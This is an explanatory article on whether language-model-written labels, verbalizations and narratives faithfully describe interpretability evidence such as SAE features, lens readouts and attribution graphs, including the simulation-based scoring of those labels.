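# How faithfully language models explain interpretability results

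## What language models are asked to explain

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers of arithmetic then change. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Their tools mostly produce more numbers, ranked lists of words, and snippets of text with a few words highlighted, and few people outside the field can understand this output. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used other language models to explain it in plain English.

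*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To get this answer, the model presumably has to use the concept of a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, so if the model does use the concept, it does so in its internal computation.

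### Activations, neurons and features

After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. Gurnee and colleagues explain that in the first layer, the activation encodes little more than the current token. After the last layer, multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the candidates for the next word. The layers in between each add something to the activation. Any information the model has computed about spiders should therefore be in the middle-layer activations, mixed in with grammar, bookkeeping and much else.

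The most obvious thing to explain is a single neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one dimension inside a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately, and counts it as active when its value is positive. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of many neurons.

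A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo the mixing. Researchers train it on a large stock of activations from one layer. Writing $x$ for an activation, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its working as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder maps the activation to a much longer list $f$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder approximately reconstructs the activation from the remaining entries. Training rewards both an accurate reconstruction and a small number of non-zero entries, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries are active on any input. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, called a feature, and the size of the entry is the feature's activation strength on that token.

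Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would represent mathematics, and another active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which would represent misspelling. But nobody picks the concepts in advance, and after training the features have index numbers but no names.

### What a feature page shows

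To find out what feature 1143 is, researchers usually start from its page on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created for browsing the insides of language models. Each page collects the evidence about one feature.

Most of that evidence consists of activating texts, passages in which the feature was strongly active, with the activation strength marked on each token. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source labelling pipeline in July 2024, gives three for one feature, with the marked tokens in italics: "he was *over the moon* to find", "laughing *till the cows come home*" and "more *than meets the eye*". Most English speakers will quickly recognize these as idioms. The size of the sample limits how many activating texts are available. For one feature in a 131,072-feature SAE, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens, and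 lists the feature as active on 0.003% of tokens, which is roughly a hundred tokens in a sample of that size.

A page also lists promoted and suppressed tokens, calculated by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, as if the feature alone determined the next word. For a feature at layer 35 in an SAE of 16,384 features, Neuronpedia lists " spider" at the top with 1.43, then " spiders" with 1.36, and further down "arach" and the Chinese word for spider. The most suppressed token is "ChildScrollView", a programming term with no relevance here. The same page puts the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active at all, at 0.213%, or one token in about 470. Ordinary text mentions spiders far less often than that, so the feature must also be active on a lot of unrelated text. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss these activations,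 which are probably weak, since EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to fit a feature's supposed concept less well.

Language models are also asked to label features. Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 1143 in a 16,384-feature SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google DeepMind. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to spiders and spider-related themes". Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the feature responds to compound or hyphenated words containing "spider" or something similar. The labels sound alike but lead to different predictions. On a passage that describes an eight-legged animal in its web without using the word "spider", the feature should be active if GPT-4o mini's label is right and inactive if Claude's is. A reader can check by reading the activating texts or typing such a passage into the site's live test, but the labels alone don't show that there is anything to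 check.

### Lenses and attribution graphs

An SAE needs training, and its features need names. A lens avoids the naming problem by reading an activation in the model's own vocabulary. It turns a middle-layer activation $h$ into a ranked list of tokens, and the common versions fit one formula:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J\,h)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that the model uses after its last layer, norm is a rescaling, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $J$ is a matrix that translates from the middle layer to the last. The logit lens, the oldest version, omits $J$ and treats middle-layer activations as if they came from the last layer. The tuned lens trains a translation to match the model's eventual output, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the middle-layer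 activation shifts the last layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts. It produced "spider" in the middle layers when applied to the sentence about webs.

The choice of lens matters a good deal. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) tried both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, using the near-identical prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens the lower layers gave "been", "not" and "a", "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" came at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which the list moved on to "legs" and "claws". The model and the prompt were the same, and anyone describing the two readouts would tell somewhat different stories about when the spider came in. (What to do about the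 claws is another question.)

Readouts also contain junk. Gurnee and colleagues found them noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. *R-lens*, a 2026 post proposing a cleaner variant, lists some of these "trash tokens": the Chinese for "locking", half of the Chinese word for "awkward", and a row of asterisks. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It gives little weight to the groups of activations that produce poor readouts and filters spurious tokens out of the result. This makes the list more readable, but the filter also partly determines what an explainer receives. The basic Jacobian lens still has trouble with concepts that take more than one token to write, because it has one direction per token.

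Researchers draw attribution graphs to show how one step leads to the next, which neither a feature nor a lens readout shows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million sparse features replace the neurons. They then traced how the features influenced one another on a single prompt, drawing the features as nodes and the influences as edges. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires two steps like the prompt about webs, the graph ran from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

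Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph describes the stand-in, so it is a hypothesis about the real model until an experiment of this kind supports it. They prune each graph, group its nodes by hand and give the features labels that they call "very rough interpretations". Even so, the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Too much to read

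A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and Kim and colleagues count dozens of activating texts for each. At one minute a feature, which is fast, one person would need nearly seven working weeks to inspect the smallest of these SAEs and about two years for the largest. Many SAEs are far larger. The comparison in *Llama Scope* (2024) includes one with 16 million features for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, each covering a single layer. At the same pace, the 34 million would take more than 270 years. Studies that inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred. Graphs take longer still, about two hours per prompt for an experienced person, according to a podcast cited in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

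Language models are cheap by comparison. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At these prices, people were unlikely to keep interpreting features themselves.

### Labels, verbalizations and narratives

Writing labels is the oldest of the jobs now given to language models. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI's interpretability team established the usual method in 2023. The team ran GPT-2 XL, a small model, on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most. They then asked GPT-4, the "explainer", for a label, which is a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another model graded the label by using it to predict the neuron's activations.

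Explainers for SAE features get similar input. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives its explainer the five texts that activate the feature most strongly, five random texts that also activate it, and the ten tokens the feature most promotes and the ten it most suppresses. The random texts are meant to keep the explainer from fitting its label to the strongest activations. One automatic labeller on Neuronpedia gets only 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten most promoted tokens. One of its recent entries for Gemma 3 27B contains the explainer's unfinished notes instead of a label. The notes list tokens such as "Lookout", "locked" and "time" and then restate the instruction to find a pattern.

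The evidence in the packet can determine what kind of label the explainer produces. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on function words and punctuation. The explainer at first found no pattern in these tokens, but changed its account given the tokens the feature promoted, such as "her", "she" and "herself". A sensible label would describe what the feature does (it promotes gendered pronouns) rather than what it responds to.

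A verbalization describes one activation in one text, rather than one feature across many texts as a label does. A model trained or prompted to read activations takes in, for instance, the list of numbers at the last word of the sentence about webs, and writes in ordinary language what that list is supposed to contain. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia hosts, are trained to do this. A verbalization is harder for a reader to check than a label, because the direct evidence behind it is several thousand raw numbers rather than a set of activating texts that the reader can reread.

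The remaining job is to write narratives, in which a language model turns the output of another tool, such as a lens readout or an attribution graph, into prose. A narrative of the Gemma readout might read: "The model recognises that the animal is a spider, and then recalls how many legs spiders have." The readout contains only words ranked by layer, so the narrator has added the claim that the spider step leads to the answer. A narrator given only the ranked list would have written the same sentence whether or not that claim was true. There is separate support for it here, since Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the "spider" direction for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of exchange produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 two-step prompts for that model and on 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

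### From the computation to the reader

All three kinds of explanation come about in the same four steps, and something can go missing at each handover.

1. The model computes. It processes the sentence about webs and produces "8", leaving an activation at every token and layer.
2. A tool extracts evidence. It captures part of what is there: the SAE's rebuild is approximate, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the few Jacobian-lens directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of an activation's variance.
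3. An explainer writes. It works from a selection of the evidence, perhaps ten texts and twenty tokens, and brings along everything it already knows about spiders. For a verbalization the evidence is the activation itself, and the explainer gets all of it.
4. A reader forms a belief. Some readers are specialists who will open the activating texts. Many will see only the explanation, and it can determine what they see in the first place: Neuronpedia lets visitors search 50 million features and other vectors by the wording of their explanations, so a feature with a wrong label is unlikely to come up when someone searches for what it really tracks.

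A model's account of its own reasoning, whether in a chat answer or in the chain of thought it writes before answering, differs from an explanation of interpretability results because no tool has read any activations to produce it. Feldhus and Kopf note that such accounts are more plausible than other kinds of explanation but are not guaranteed to be faithful to the computation.

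## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of "plausible" and "faithful". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Neither implies the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, which they think may be the worst case, the judge may rely on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

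People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility.

### Faithful to the evidence or to the computation

Jacovi and Goldberg had explanations of a model's decisions in mind. With interpretability results, a tool comes between the model and the explainer, so an explanation can be faithful in two ways. It is faithful to the evidence if the tool's output supports every claim in it, and faithful to the computation if those claims are true of the model's internal workings.

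An explanation can be faithful to the evidence but false of the computation, or the reverse. The narrative about Gemma and the spider's legs may well be true of the computation, but the ranked words alone don't support it. If a narrator had only the logit lens readout and wrote that Gemma doesn't represent spiders until after layer 26, that would be faithful to the evidence but probably false of the computation, since the Jacobian lens finds "spiders" several layers earlier.

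For labels, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give an exact version of faithfulness to the evidence. Write $S_E$ for the set of strings that a label $E$ describes, $Q$ for a set of test strings and $a(q)$ for the neuron's activation on string $q$. The label is right if

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E \quad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

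If a neuron's label is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should be active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza". The label fails if the neuron is inactive on something the label covers or active on something it doesn't. Even this simple label is ambiguous, since English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, and remark that explanations often need their own explanations.

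A label can fit every example the explainer was given and still fail this test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. An existing label for it was "third-person singular verbs". "Hates" is such a verb, so the label would look right to anyone reading the activating texts, but new texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature.

Faithfulness to the computation is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two versions. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the model's own. For the sentence about webs, the explanation that the model simply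 associates "webs" with "8" would be behaviourally faithful. But it would predict the wrong intermediate activations if the model in fact goes through the concept of a spider.

A single label falls well short of the stricter standard because it describes one feature and leaves out almost everything else that happens between input and output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will fully meet such a standard. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will always be wrong on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

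Faithfulness also differs from completeness. A label about spiders could correctly describe the layer-35 feature's strongest activations but omit most of its other activations.

Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and so make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

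### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A label can describe the input side of a feature, meaning the texts that activate it, or the output side, meaning its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. "Business competition" describes the input side well and "war" describes the output side well, but neither is a good label for the whole feature. Together they suggest that the feature promotes the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

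Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the input and output sides separately. For the input side, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output side, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a language model had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

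Labels written from activating texts usually did better on the input test than labels written from promoted tokens, but worse on the output test. On one group of Gemma 2 features, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from promoted tokens. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results.

They also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation, so a reader could not infer what the feature does from what activates it.

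Most researchers check only how well a label describes the inputs that produce an activation. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that graded labels by using them to simulate activations and three that graded them by intervening on the model.

### From a good score to a true account

Suppose a feature has the label "references to spiders", and a scorer uses this label to predict the feature's activations accurately. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents spiders with this feature and uses it to answer questions about them. The conclusion depends on five premises:

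1. The label predicts the feature's activations on the test texts.
2. It would predict them about as well on other texts.
3. It predicts them because of something the model learned in training.
4. The model uses the feature for what the label describes.
5. No incompatible account fits the evidence equally well.

A good score supports premise 1, and the other four need evidence of their own.

### One neuron with three meanings

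The best-known case against premise 2 predates language-model explainers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model. The paper treated each of the 768 entries in a final-layer activation as a neuron and looked for patterns in the ten sentences that activated it most.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A label based on one of these collections could be faithful to its evidence, but it would be wrong about the other two.

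Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the 25 neurons they examined and 82% of 33 randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of 29 randomly chosen groups of sentences. These samples are small, but they leave little reason to think that a clear pattern distinguishes a neuron from a random direction.

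Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. The annotators contributed too. One found patterns in 56% of the cases they looked at, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per case.

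Bolukbasi and colleagues found words whose frequency steadily rose or fell along a neuron's direction in all four collections, so they did not conclude that every apparent meaning is an illusion. This was true of only 1.9% of the word–neuron pairs they checked, but chance alone would produce almost none. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less of a concern for neurons that predict a particular next token, provided that researchers check them on varied text. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a deliberately mixed collection. The defence is reasonable, but the paper concedes that a neuron that responds strongly in only one kind of text could still mislead researchers.

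A varied sample of text can also miss some of what activates a feature. Some SAE features seem "dead", meaning that no text in the sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the features trained on whole-layer activations and 9% of those trained on the output of feed-forward networks. The features they activated weren't dead, but most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, so it's unclear how often these features matter in ordinary use.

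### Good labels for random networks

Premise 3 rests on the plausible assumption that if a feature responds reliably to one kind of text, the model learned to recognize it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label a hundred features from each SAE and grade the labels.

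In many settings, the labels for random models scored about as well as the labels for trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In a control condition, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token had appeared before. Scores then fell to about the level of guessing. The labelling method can therefore fail when the activations contain no consistent structure, but that structure doesn't have to come from training for the labels to score well.

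The structure may come from the text itself. Suppose $z$ is a long list recording which words or topics are present, with nearly every entry zero, and the network receives a compressed version, $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the activation is still built from the same sparse list $z$, which an SAE may be able to recover. A random network can therefore have a feature that is active whenever the word "spider" appears. The label "the word spider" would be correct and earn a high score, although the network has learned nothing about spiders. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that this explanation is plausible, and that random networks may even add sparse structure. They leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

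Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one token or a few. The result is therefore most worrying for labels that name a particular word, and probably less so for labels that describe an abstract theme. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They suggest that an SAE might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation a random network performs, in which case the mistake is to treat the score as evidence of learning.

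In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In one version, they gave each feature a random direction and let training change it only slightly. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The features also did as well as a normal SAE's in a causal test, in which researchers edit an activation so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

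"Slightly" here means by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a direction considerable room for learning. When the researchers instead froze the part of the SAE that determines which texts activate each feature at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. That seems right, because a normal SAE could have found real features and still scored barely higher than a partly random one.

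### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full interpretability analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Heap and colleagues' labels for random networks are an example.

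The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and checking whether the real network does better. If $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the real network's score and $T^{(b)}$ is the score of the $b$-th of $B$ copies, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

A small value means that randomized copies rarely match the real network. If none matches, twenty copies are enough to bring the value down to 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

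The paper tries this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the randomized copies. In a small Pythia model, probes could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from the token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. Random layers made this information harder to read, while trained layers made it slightly easier, and by the final layer probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random one. So the test can detect learned structure, but it shows much less of it than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

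Researchers could test labels the same way, by labelling features from randomized copies and comparing the scores. Passing would support premise 3 but wouldn't show that any particular label is right. The paper calls the test a low bar.

### Encoded, used, and overdetermined

A trained model can also encode a concept without using it, which is the problem with premise 4. Huang and colleagues propose an intervention to test whether the model uses the concept. Suppose a neuron has the label "years", and the model correctly completes "The year after Y is" for any year. They record the neuron's activation on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the neuron carries the year, the model's output should change to match the first prompt. When they applied such tests to high-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their labels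 suggested.

If an activation contains information about spiders that later layers ignore, a verbalization that mentions spiders is faithful to the activation but misleading about how the model reached its answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends treating both SAE features and verbalizations as candidates until an intervention supports them.

Interventions don't always show which explanation is faithful, because several may pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this problem for premise 5 with a system of two components, $A$ and $B$. Each copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who removes $B$ finds that the output is still correct, and may conclude that $A$ produces it. A researcher who removes $A$ can make an equally good case for $B$. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help,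 since the two are equally simple.

A different intervention does help. When the input is 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output to 1. The explanation that mentions only $B$ can't predict this. Setting $B$ to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that mentions only $A$, so the correct explanation must include both. In a large network, however, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Redundant routes like these might be one reason why swaps such as "spider" for "ant" didn't always change Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer as predicted.

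Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network contains a true explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more pragmatic view and treats explanations as simplified models built for particular questions. The disagreement matters less than it may seem because, even if there is one true explanation, researchers can claim to have found it only if their evidence rules out the alternatives.

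### When faithfulness to the evidence is enough

A label that is faithful only to the evidence can still be useful. Huang and colleagues strongly criticize the GPT-2 XL labels but still think the labels can help researchers explore hypotheses. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because the purpose of that work is to generate hypotheses, which are tested later.

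How faithful a label needs to be depends on how it will be used. To find passages about spiders in a large collection of text, someone can use a feature that is reliably active on them, even if the model doesn't use that feature. Premises 1 and 2 are enough for this, and a feature from a random network might work. Someone who wants to stop the model from discussing spiders by switching the feature off also needs premise 4, and needs to know that the model won't produce the same answer without the feature.

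## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations

Anyone who uses a label needs it to predict when the feature is active, even if they only want to search for passages about spiders. Researchers usually test this by giving a language model the label and asking it to predict where the feature is active. The main scores differ in what the model predicts and which texts it is given.

### Simulation scoring

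Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used three steps to label and score each neuron in GPT-2 XL.

1. The explainer, GPT-4, reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, laid out as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and writes a label.
2. The scorer, also GPT-4, reads other texts. It has the label but not the activations, and it predicts, or "simulates", the neuron's activation on every token.
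3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the simulated and the true activations, which is the score.

Writing $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages over all the tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Doubling every simulated activation would leave the score unchanged, because the score depends on the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

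Suppose that a neuron responds to both "spider" and "web", but the explainer has labelled it "spiders". The scorer reads "A hairy spider's web", which we can treat as five tokens:

| | A | hairy | spider | 's | web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2.8 and the simulated ones 1.6. The top of the fraction comes to 33.6 and the two sums of squares to 60.8 and 37.2, so

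$$r = \frac{33.6}{\sqrt{60.8 \times 37.2}} \approx 0.71$$

The label misses one of the neuron's two triggers and still scores 0.71, because the scorer was nearly right about the largest activation and about the tokens where the neuron didn't activate. If the label had been "spiders and webs" and the scorer had predicted 5 for "web", the score would have been 0.99.

### Which texts to score on

A typical neuron is rarely active, so a few random texts might contain no activations for the scorer to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a "top-and-random" mixture of texts. According to Huang and colleagues, the published scores come from ten excerpts per neuron, five containing its highest activations and five chosen at random.

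Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixture. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label could cover all their activations. Testing mostly on the strongest activations shows how well the method might work if researchers found units with a single meaning. This is a sensible way to evaluate a method, but it limits how much we can learn about any one label from its score. OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, takes a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

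### Ablation scoring

A correlation shows how closely the simulated activations resemble the true ones, but not whether the remaining differences matter to the model. Bills and colleagues had a more direct test for this, ablation scoring, which they treated as the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

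$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation. AvgJSD is the average over tokens of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as using the mean does.

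Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the OpenAI team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, because GPT-4 might have been writing labels that helped another copy of GPT-4 predict activations but made little sense to people.

Ablation scoring still doesn't test whether a label describes what the neuron does. The label is used only to predict activations, which the model then processes as usual. In OpenAI's example, a neuron labelled "full stops" might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help them count sentences. The label could get a perfect ablation score in either case.

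### The scores for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), and most of their labels scored badly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalyses the OpenAI data, gives an average score of 0.15. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, or 0.6%. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low.

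These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from GPT-4 explaining a 2019 model's neurons in 2023. They also depend on the scorer, so scores from different scorers aren't directly comparable. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) re-examined 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.160 using GPT-4's stored predictions. An open scorer with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.125, although the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant. A scorer called Jev averaged about 0.04 more than GPT-4.

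Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran the method with the cheaper GPT-3.5 as scorer. GPT-4's labels for randomly chosen neurons scored 0.12 on average. For neurons chosen because OpenAI's labels had scored above 0.35, new labels from the same prompt averaged 0.23. The weaker scorer probably accounts for part of the drop. The rest may be regression to the mean, since some neurons will have passed 0.35 partly because of which ten excerpts the scorer happened to be given.

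Five of the researchers also rated labels for neurons of this second kind, without knowing which prompt had produced each label. They compared the labels with the activations displayed on OpenAI's website and gave GPT-4's labels an average of about 4.4 out of 5. So the specialists rated these labels very highly, even though the labels were fairly poor at predicting activations.

Bills and colleagues also tried changing the neuron to suit the label. They started from a random direction in activation space, had GPT-4 label it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulated ones. Repeating these steps produced directions in layer 10 with an average score of 0.718, which was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the layer's own neurons. Those neurons averaged 0.147. The result suggested that scores were low partly because neurons were the wrong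 things to label, and researchers soon turned to SAE features.

### Labels as classifiers

The compute needed for simulation became harder to ignore with SAE features, because there are so many of them. EleutherAI also had a more basic objection, that simulation scoring mostly measures recall. For example, a feature might be active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, because it covers all the activating texts, but low precision, because it also covers many texts on which the feature is inactive. A scorer that predicted activity on every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall.

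*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) proposed treating a label as a classifier that separates texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it isn't. An SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all, and a score loses little by ignoring how strong the activation is. Paulo and colleagues developed five scores and released their code as a library called Delphi.

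**Detection** tests whether a scorer can pick out whole passages that activate the feature. The scorer gets the label and five passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. One worked example in the prompt has a label about the tight end position in American football. The right answer is 1 for a passage about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and 0 for one about a defensive end at Louisiana State University.

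**Fuzzing** tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer gets passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the label. Wrongly marked passages have random tokens marked.

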